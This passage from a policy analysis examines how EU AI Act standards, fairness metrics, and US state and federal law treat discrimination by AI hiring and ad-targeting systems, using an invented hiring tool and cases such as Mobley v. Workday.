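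The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on grounds of sex. It found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. In October, France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion and classified the practice as indirect discrimination. Neither decision is binding, and Meta disagreed with the French one.

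The complainants won without access to the model, using only the adverts and Facebook's own figures on who saw them. This evidence was enough to call for an explanation from Meta. The decisions also concerned Meta because it ran the algorithm, although it wasn't the employer and no advertiser had asked it to favour either sex.

A system that aims to show people adverts they are likely to click on might well predict those clicks accurately, but that wouldn't answer the complaint, because past clicks partly reflect the same stereotypes and a woman who never sees the mechanic's job can't apply for it. The gaps in these cases were so wide that neither body needed to say how small a gap would have been acceptable. A hiring tool that selects 50% of one group and 38% of another is much harder to judge.

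### Can a metric settle the question?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that no metric can determine whether a system discriminates under EU law. Judges choose which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disadvantage must be to count as discrimination, and their choices vary between cases.

The Court of Justice's decisions illustrate this. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court said this gap did not appear large enough to show indirect discrimination, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, which would pass the American four-fifths rule. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords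 found that the persistent gap did disadvantage women, but accepted the government's justification. In *CHEZ* (2015), which concerned electricity meters hung out of reach in a mainly Roma district, the Court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be especially serious or obvious.

But a provider can't wait for a judge, since Article 9 requires it to choose metrics and thresholds before it sells anything. Wachter and colleagues themselves propose a standard measure for presenting the evidence, called conditional demographic disparity. It starts from a simple comparison:

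demographic disparity = group's share of the people rejected − group's share of the people advanced

Group B makes up 248 of the 548 people the hiring tool rejected (45.3%) and 152 of the 452 it advanced (33.6%), a disparity of 11.6 percentage points. The tester then sorts people into categories by some relevant trait, say experience, repeats the calculation within each category, and averages the results, weighted by the number of people in each.

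| Experience | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 270 of 450 (60%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Less than three years | 30 of 150 (20%) | 44 of 220 (20%) |
| All | 300 of 600 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) |

The tool advances the same share of both groups within each category, so the conditional disparity is zero. The whole gap arises because 75% of group A has at least three years' experience, compared with 45% of group B.

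This helps an investigator, who now knows to look at how the tool treats experience, but it doesn't show that the gap is lawful. If group B consists of women, many of whom took time off to raise children, the weight the tool gives to experience may be indirect discrimination. In *Cadman* (2006), the Court accepted that employers may generally reward length of service through pay, because experience usually helps people do their jobs better. But it required a specific justification where a worker raises serious doubts about whether that is true of their job. The formula gives zero whether or not three years' experience helps in this particular office job, so settling that question requires evidence about the job itself.

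The final decision should therefore not be automated, but metrics are still useful. A fixed trigger, such as an impact ratio below 0.80 or a statistically significant gap, could determine when a provider must write a justification, making large disparities harder to ignore. Developers might, however, treat the trigger as a safe limit, as many have done with the four-fifths rule. A provider that reports conditional disparity should therefore also report the unadjusted figure and explain why it held experience constant, since an employer might have to defend that choice in court.

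## How do technical standards give the EU requirements their content?

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data. European standards are meant to turn such phrases into steps that a provider can carry out and an authority can check. By December 2026 only one of these standards had legal effect, and it concerns how a provider organises its work. The standards on risk, bias and accuracy were still in preparation, and the draft on risk lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

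### From a request to a presumption

The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. It first requested AI standards in 2023, before the Act passed, and replaced that request in 2025. The Commission asked the two organisations to cover ten areas, including risk management, datasets, accuracy and robustness.

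A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, universities, consultancies, trade unions and campaign groups. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials followed the committee as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't write the text or vote on it.

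A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote on whether it is good enough. JTC 21 then revises the draft, the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The published standard is voluntary. It gains legal force only if the Commission reviews it, concludes that it reflects the Act and cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

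EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI Act standard to have completed all these steps. The draft failed its first vote in January 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce, reports that too few national bodies voted in favour, and that those that did represented too small a share of the population. JTC 21 also had to address 1,288 comments. A revised text passed, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

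Once a standard is cited, providers that follow it have a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts their compliance has to disprove it. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to the standard lists these requirements and the clauses that correspond to them. Following EN 18286, for example, does not help a provider show that 80% accuracy is "appropriate".

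Even for quality management, it is not entirely clear that the presumption applies. In a recital to its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17. The Commission seems to think the presumption can cover Article 17 too, since it considered whether an international standard could provide one for that article.

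The presumption also concerns only the AI Act, so it is no defence if a rejected applicant sues the employer for indirect discrimination.

If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a cited standard doesn't fully satisfy the law, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Providers that go their own way

A provider can meet the Act's requirements without following a harmonised standard, but its technical documentation must then describe the solutions it adopted and, if an authority asks, the provider must show that they meet the requirements. A large company with its own lawyers may be willing to do this, while a recruitment software firm with ten employees will probably buy the standard and follow it. Providers of some biometric systems have a stronger reason to follow the standards, because those that haven't fully applied them must use an outside body to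 assess their systems.

If no standard exists, the legal duties still apply. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself as a fallback. It can do this if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late, or produce standards that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

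In its February reply, the European Commission said it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards.

### The standards in December 2026

These are the standards most relevant to reliability and non-discrimination.

| Standard | Subject | Article it supports | Latest known stage |
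|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry from May to July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft out for comment in autumn 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | New project since August 2026 |
| No separate project listed | Robustness | 15 | Unclear |

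In February, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both accuracy and robustness and was nearly ready for enquiry. By July that number had been given to a draft on transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list of the committee's major projects, included no general standard on either accuracy or robustness. A standard on accuracy reappeared on 4 August as prEN 18229-4, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* mentions only accuracy.

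Robustness may be brought back in a further part of the same series. If it is not, the Act will still require robustness as well as accuracy, but providers could have no general European standard on, for example, how well a hiring tool should cope with CVs that a chatbot has rewritten.

CEN and CENELEC had wanted the main standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the shortcuts they adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so they could publish the bias standard with a mistake that a charity had already pointed out.

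EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to the Official Journal. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about May 2027 and the bias standard in about November 2027, only weeks before the duties for recruitment tools begin. Skipping the formal vote could save some time. The accuracy standard would have to progress much faster to be cited before those duties begin. A provider planning to sell a new hiring tool in December 2027 can't realistically wait for any of these standards, because collecting test data takes months.

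### What the drafts ask of a provider

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), in the version that went to enquiry, covers acceptable limits in more detail than the other drafts. It takes its approach from product safety and treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The provider sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, analyses the risks, tests the system according to a written plan and reduces the risks it finds. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, first for individual risks and then for the system as a whole. The draft requires the criteria to be objective "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

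This would still constrain the provider of the invented hiring tool. To accept a gap in selection rates of up to 15 percentage points, it would need evidence for that limit and would have to take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice. If most competing tools had gaps below 10 points with similar accuracy, a limit of 15 would be hard to defend. But if competitors don't publish their gaps, nobody can tell what good practice is. The provider's own alternative version, with a gap of 9 points and the same number of correct decisions, would also count against a limit of 15, but a provider that never looked for an alternative wouldn't have such a result in its files.

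Judging risk by probability and severity works better for some harms than others. An engineer can accept one minor burn per million uses of a kettle, but setting an acceptable probability of unlawful discrimination seems wrong, because the law forbids discrimination however rarely it happens. Still, whether indirect discrimination is unlawful depends on its justification, so a process that makes the provider write down its aims and reasons could produce useful evidence. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is "informative", meaning it is advice rather than a requirement.

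The quality management standard is about procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) is its enquiry draft, which JTC 21 later revised. The draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act and, unlike the general quality standard ISO 9001, leaves out customers' expectations. Its chapters cover tasks such as identifying the applicable rules, checking the system, managing data and suppliers, controlling changes and reporting incidents. An informative annex describes how to consult people whose rights the system may affect.

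The scope of the bias standard may prove as important as its measures. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes prEN 18283 as covering the assessment and treatment of bias in data and in models, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the hiring tool is specified to favour people with at least three years' experience, and this preference causes the whole 12-point gap, the provider could argue that the preference is wanted and so falls outside the standard. The word "including" allows a broader reading, but the final text should settle the point, because a deliberate preference can still be indirect discrimination.

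Davenport's outline from June 2025 had sections on managing and assessing bias, reducing it in raw data and in the labels people add, and limiting the effects of any that remains. The working group had left out the rules on using sensitive data to look for bias. Davenport said this was because those rules give conditional permission rather than impose a requirement, and because the committee lacked the knowledge to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

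The companion draft on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness and completeness, according to ETUC. These metrics could help determine how many people from group B the provider needs to test.

None of the published texts and summaries sets a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. A standard could still help without setting one, by specifying whether a limit applies to the measured gap or to the whole confidence interval. Two providers with the same results and the same limit would then at least reach the same conclusion.

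The Commission might demand more precision than the drafts offer. Under its review checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. When officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main complaints was the level of detail in the technical requirements. A standard that lets each provider set its own limit would probably leave room for arbitrary choices, unless the rules for setting the limit are strict.

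### Why NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 don't count

A provider that follows the NIST framework or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited either document in the Official Journal. The NIST framework would also be a weak basis for a presumption. Organisations can choose which of its outcomes to pursue, so an authority cannot infer anything definite from the fact that a provider follows it.

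ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and the Commission assessed whether it could serve for Article 17 but decided against it because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the two management systems. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 considers effects on people and society, but manages them in light of its own objectives. It might reasonably rank the loss of a major customer above the rejection of 84 qualified applicants. The draft European standard on risk management states that it is not for managing risks to organisations, so a provider using it would have to start from the harm to the applicants.

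In early 2026, CEN and CENELEC consulted their members on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. ETUC notes that the standard is not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act. If CEN and CENELEC adopt it, vendors will be able to advertise compliance with an "EN" standard, which buyers may mistake for a harmonised one.

The Commission has no general objection to international standards. JTC 21 has worked with ISO and IEC on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. ETUC expects the standard to support at least part of the Act's record-keeping duty if the Commission approves it.

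Two ISO/IEC documents on bias can help providers in the meantime. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, including demographic parity and equalised odds. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) is a technical specification on treating unwanted bias in classification (predicting a category) and regression (predicting a number). The specification fits the hiring tool, which sorts applicants into two categories, but would be less useful for a language model that summarises CVs. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity or sets a maximum acceptable gap.

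### From a NIST file to an EU file

The work behind a NIST file is still useful in Europe. The table compares the records the hiring tool's provider might have with what the AI Act would require.

| Record made under the NIST framework | EU duty it supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and setting (Map 1.1) | Risk management, Article 9 | Foreseeable misuse, such as choosing nurses with a tool for office jobs |
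| Risk tolerance (Map 1.5) | Acceptable residual risk, Article 9 | Limits based on harm to applicants and chosen before the test |
| Source and date of the 1,000 test applications (Measure 2.1) | Data quality, Article 10 | The same checks for training data, and evidence that the data suit each country of sale |
| True positive rate of 80%, no tests on senior posts (Measure 2.5) | Accuracy, Articles 13 and 15 | A declaration of these facts in the instructions for use |
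| Selection rates of 50% and 38% (Measure 2.11) | Search for bias, Article 10 | Measures to prevent and reduce harmful bias, and written reasons for using any sensitive data |
| Monthly selection rates (Measure 2.4) | Monitoring, Article 72 | A formal monitoring plan and a procedure for reporting serious incidents |
| Names of responsible staff (Govern 2.1) | Quality management, Article 17 | The full set of written procedures, for which EN 18286 is now the obvious model |

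The NIST framework lacks some of the Act's formal requirements, such as a declaration of conformity signed by the provider and registration of the system in the EU database.

The provider already has most of the measurements, but it can't reuse all of them. Because Article 9 calls for thresholds defined in advance, and the provider measured the 12-point gap before choosing a limit, it should now set the limit, record its reasons and test the tool again on new applicants.

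### Private committees and fundamental rights

How much disparity to tolerate is both a political and a technical question, and some critics don't want standards committees to answer it. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that standards bodies should not define fundamental rights or ethical values. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that the public should know who writes harmonised standards and whose interests those people represent, because the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016) that such standards are part of EU law.

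The public can currently learn very little about how these standards are written. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the committees, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing other participants' identities or employers. The membership list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. When Corporate Europe Observatory requested minutes and affiliations, the Commission answered that it didn't receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations, although five officials in the responsible unit have access to the committee's online folders.

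The finished text of a standard usually costs money, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a download for purchase. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission accepts that it must disclose those that have become part of EU law. A rejected applicant could therefore ask the Commission for a copy of EN 18286. She would be much less likely to get the minutes that explain its wording, because the Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

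Corporate Europe Observatory also said that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied with a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is only moderately reassuring. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions that they may not be representative. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the complaint had asked for those clients' names. The number of experts in each group also doesn't show which of them have time to draft the standards.

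The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later emphasises that request in its title, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

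Defenders of the system say it needs industry's expertise, because people who build hiring tools know which tests are feasible, while a committee of lawyers might demand data that no employer has. But expertise in machine learning is no guide to how much disadvantage is justified. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights were a new challenge for product standards, and said far more rights experts were taking part than usual. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, is among the participants. CEN and CENELEC also have an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which should give them better advice, though only national standards bodies vote.

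The EU also helps fund the participation of groups that represent the public. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 a year for ETUC, but these have to cover standards of every kind, from toys to software.

Speed is a weaker argument for relying on standards, even though standards bodies can in principle update a technical text faster than legislators can amend a law. These standards were late enough to help delay the law itself, and the shortcuts adopted to catch up leave less time to deal with objections.

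The Commission's review is a better answer to the critics because the committee's standard has no legal effect until a public institution accepts it. But the Commission's main power is to refuse a standard. It says it cannot interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Refusing a late standard would also leave providers without one to follow, so the Commission will be under pressure to accept an imperfect one.

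Providers do not have to follow the standards, but this freedom may be of little use to a small firm, since proving compliance another way could cost more.

The critics are right about the secrecy, but JTC 21 has not so far decided how much disparity is acceptable. Its risk draft leaves that decision to each provider, and the public will probably see even less of a provider's reasoning than of the committee's. If the Commission cites the current draft, a provider that followed the process and set its limit at 15 points would be presumed to comply. An authority that thought 15 was too many would have to show that the criteria weren't objective or that the provider had ignored the state of the art. The Commission could avoid this by asking for stricter rules on how providers set their limits, or by writing common specifications on the ground that the standard doesn't do enough to protect fundamental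 rights.

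## What legal weight do voluntary frameworks carry in the United States?

Following a voluntary framework gives an American company little formal protection against a discrimination claim. Colorado passed the most ambitious protection of this kind in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, and Texas has a narrow one. Elsewhere, the main legal effect of following the NIST framework is to create test results and records that both the company and the people suing it can use as evidence.

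### Five ways a framework gains legal force

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | A statute gives a defence or a favourable presumption to companies that follow a named framework | Texas's defence for companies that find their own violations |
| Rule for government agencies | The government orders its own agencies to follow certain practices | Federal requirements for "high-impact" AI |
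| Supervisor's expectation | A regulator's examiners look for good practice when they inspect a company | Guidance on banks' statistical models |
| Contract | A buyer makes the framework a condition of purchase | An employer demands error rates by group from a vendor |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A court compares what a company did with what a careful one would do | A patient sues a hospital over a missed diagnosis |

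A safe harbour is the most valuable to a company because it can find out what it has to do before anyone sues. Evidence of care is the least predictable because a judge or jury decides afterwards how much weight to give the company's efforts.

The best argument for safe harbours is that they encourage companies to look for problems. A provider that tests its tool and finds a 12-point gap in selection rates has created evidence against itself, so without some protection its lawyers may prefer that it not test. But the NIST framework has no pass mark, so a legislature that rewards companies for following it may be rewarding paperwork. If the statute refers to the latest version of the framework, NIST can also change the effect of state law by editing the framework.

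### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's first AI law required developers (roughly, providers) and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. An employer using the hypothetical hiring tool would have had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment at least yearly, and tell the state's attorney general if it discovered discrimination.

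The employer's programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable document. An employer that met this requirement and its other duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. A company that found a violation, for instance through its own testing, and fixed it also had a defence if it was otherwise following one of these frameworks.

If the attorney general had sued the employer over the hiring tool's 12-point gap, and the employer had produced its programme and assessments, the attorney general would have had to show a lack of care in some other way. For example, the attorney general could have proved that the employer ignored the provider's offer of the alternative version with the smaller gap. The presumption applied only in cases brought by the attorney general, so it would not have helped the employer against a rejected applicant suing under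 employment law.

In April 2026 xAI challenged the Act in federal court. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), xAI argued that the Act violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department asked to join the case. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June, but according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), a court order of 27 April blocked its enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the Trump administration had also issued an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, though. Colorado's own legislature removed the duties, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

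### What Colorado will require instead

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives no credit for following a framework, imposes no duty of care and requires no impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, a provider must tell employers what its tool is for, which categories of data it was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how to monitor it and review its decisions.

The word "known" weakens this duty because the new law doesn't require providers to compare groups. A provider that has measured a precision of 63% in group B arguably has a limitation to disclose, but one that never compared the groups doesn't.

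The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the tool's role and how to get more information. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data, such as a missing job, but not the score itself, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply default to the tool's output. The tool rejected 548 people in the invented test. Giving each of them a 15-minute review would take 137 hours, which an employer might well call commercially unreasonable.

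These rights could help some of the 84 qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected. They do much less about discrimination, because the notices don't have to include any comparison between groups.

Existing discrimination law still applies. Under SB 26-189, neither complying with it nor using an automated tool is a defence to a discrimination claim. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence since 1 October, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

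When an applicant wins such a claim under Colorado law, the court divides responsibility between the provider and the employer according to their relative fault. If it awarded $100,000 and found the provider 60% at fault, the provider would normally owe $60,000. The ban on indemnity clauses generally prevents the provider from using its contract to make the employer repay that share, but the provider could buy insurance. A provider that has supplied the required documents is not liable for uses it never intended or advertised, such as an employer choosing nurses with a tool built for hiring office workers.

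### Was the repeal a good idea?

Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes extensive opposition from industry. Both houses passed the replacement by overwhelming majorities. Its supporters have a point, because the 2024 Act set no numerical threshold for "reasonable care". A small employer could have paid for an assessment every year without learning whether a 12-point gap was acceptable.

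EPIC objects that the new law drops important testing requirements, exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools and gives individuals no right to sue under it. The exemptions are broad. For example, a Colorado hospital must comply when it uses AI to hire nurses but is mostly exempt when treating patients with it. Enforcement may also be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need one more employee working two-fifths of full time. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks correction is possible.

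Losing the impact assessments probably matters more than losing the duty of care, which overlapped with discrimination law that still applies. The assessments would have produced records that investigators could use, and SB 26-189 provides no substitute for them. Colorado's privacy law requires some companies that profile people to disclose whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias, but it doesn't cover job applicants.

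### Texas requires intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. The hiring tool's 12-point gap alone would therefore not violate the Act, and might not even if the provider knew about the gap and kept selling the tool. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that Texas courts may look to, the US Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely accepting that effect.

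Under the Texas law, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, a state agency's guidelines or an internal review. Only a defendant relying on an internal review must also substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the framework for systems that produce text, images and similar content, or with another recognised framework. Following NIST without discovering the violation in one of these four ways does not qualify a company for this defence.

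This defence is poorly suited to discrimination, because a company usually knows its own intentions without a review. It could help a large provider whose review finds that one engineer had deliberately marked down older applicants. Read literally, the defence doesn't require the provider to fix the problem, though a court might hesitate to read it that way. Separately, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice and can't sue a company that corrects the violation, documents the correction and changes its policies. The penalty for a violation that can't be corrected is $80,000 to $200,000.

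The Texas attorney general can ask a company which metrics it uses, but the Act doesn't require it to have any. The complaints system is for "consumers", and the definition excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected job applicant may not be able to use it. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* lists erroneous decisions among the dangers witnesses described, but the Act contains no accuracy requirement. The Act also overrides local AI rules, so Texas cities can't copy New York City's audit law for hiring tools.

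| | Colorado's 2024 Act (never took effect) | Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Texas (since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty | No intentional discrimination |
| Required assessment | At least once a year | None | None |
| Credit for following NIST | Helped to earn a presumption of reasonable care, and formed part of a defence | None | Part of one defence, for internal reviews |
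| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Mainly the attorney general |

### The discrimination law that applies anyway

Federal discrimination statutes apply to a decision whether or not a company used AI to make it, and they give no special protection to companies that follow a voluntary framework.

| Statute | What it covers | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes. Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991 |
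| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment: people aged 40 and over | Yes, the Supreme Court held in 2005, but courts disagree about job applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment and many services: disability | Yes. It restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including home loans | Yes, the Supreme Court held in 2015 |
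| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit of all kinds | Disputed |

Records made under the NIST framework can still matter in these cases. If the hiring tool has a disparate impact under Title VII, the employer must show that using it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The evidence of validity that NIST's Measure 2.5 calls for is close to what the employer would need. But the same records might show that the provider knew about the alternative version with a smaller gap and chose not to sell it.

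### Can applicants sue the software vendor?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on whether the company that makes a hiring tool is liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and alleges that he was turned down for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

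Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. The federal employment statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that customers of the vendor, Workday, let its software reject candidates. Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers.

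Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. The employers have no discriminatory intent, so if the vendor isn't liable as their agent, it seems nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She also saw no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a person doing the same job. Her reasoning would expose the provider of the invented tool to liability, because the tool decides who gets an interview. A vendor whose software only applied an employer's own rules, such as requiring a licence, would have a better defence.

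In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 did. In March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026), she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. In June she held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday's conduct at its California headquarters even when the applicant and the job are outside the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds that she allowed a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to proceed.

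On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored or screened most of the 15,000. It also points out that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from almost 500 that hadn't.

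That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join such a lawsuit have nearly all been rejected, and their accounts would look similar whether or not the tool was biased. Comparing selection rates with the feature on and off would be far more informative. Workday's point about data is more serious. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. Graduation dates might serve as a rough substitute, since Mobley's CV, for example, shows he graduated in 1995.

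Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that they did and says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The quality of that testing has not yet mattered, because the main rulings so far have concerned whom the law covers and what the plaintiffs may claim.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

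On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools. In its June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department went further and attacked the constitutional basis of disparate-impact liability.

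None of this changes Title VII, which will continue to allow disparate-impact claims unless Congress amends it or a court strikes that part down. A worker must first file a charge with the EEOC, but can then sue even if the agency doesn't pursue the case. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* therefore predicts few or no new cases of this kind from the federal government, and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

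Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for the EEOC in uncovering disparities. The EEOC can investigate and demand an employer's records before it sues, while a rejected applicant often doesn't know that a tool scored her. The EEOC's retreat therefore mainly makes disparities less likely to be discovered, and does less to change whether they are unlawful.

The bigger threat to these claims is that the Supreme Court might accept the constitutional objection that disparate-impact liability conflicts with equal protection because it pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Justice Scalia raised this possible conflict in *Ricci* in 2009, and the Court has not resolved it. Defenders reply that an employer can choose a better test for everyone, as with the alternative version of the hiring tool, without looking at any individual applicant's race.

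### Credit

The retreat has gone furthest in lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, published a final rule removing the "effects test", its term for disparate impact. The rule's effective date was 21 July. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The firm considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the statute.

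On 27 May two non-profit groups and two companies sued to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which does statistical analysis for clients such as banks, and SolasAI, a software developer. The companies presumably expect to sell less fairness testing if lenders face less legal risk from disparities.

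The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it. The CFPB therefore has a better argument for excluding disparate impact than an agency would have under Title VII. But since 2024 courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's view, so they may reject the bureau's reading.

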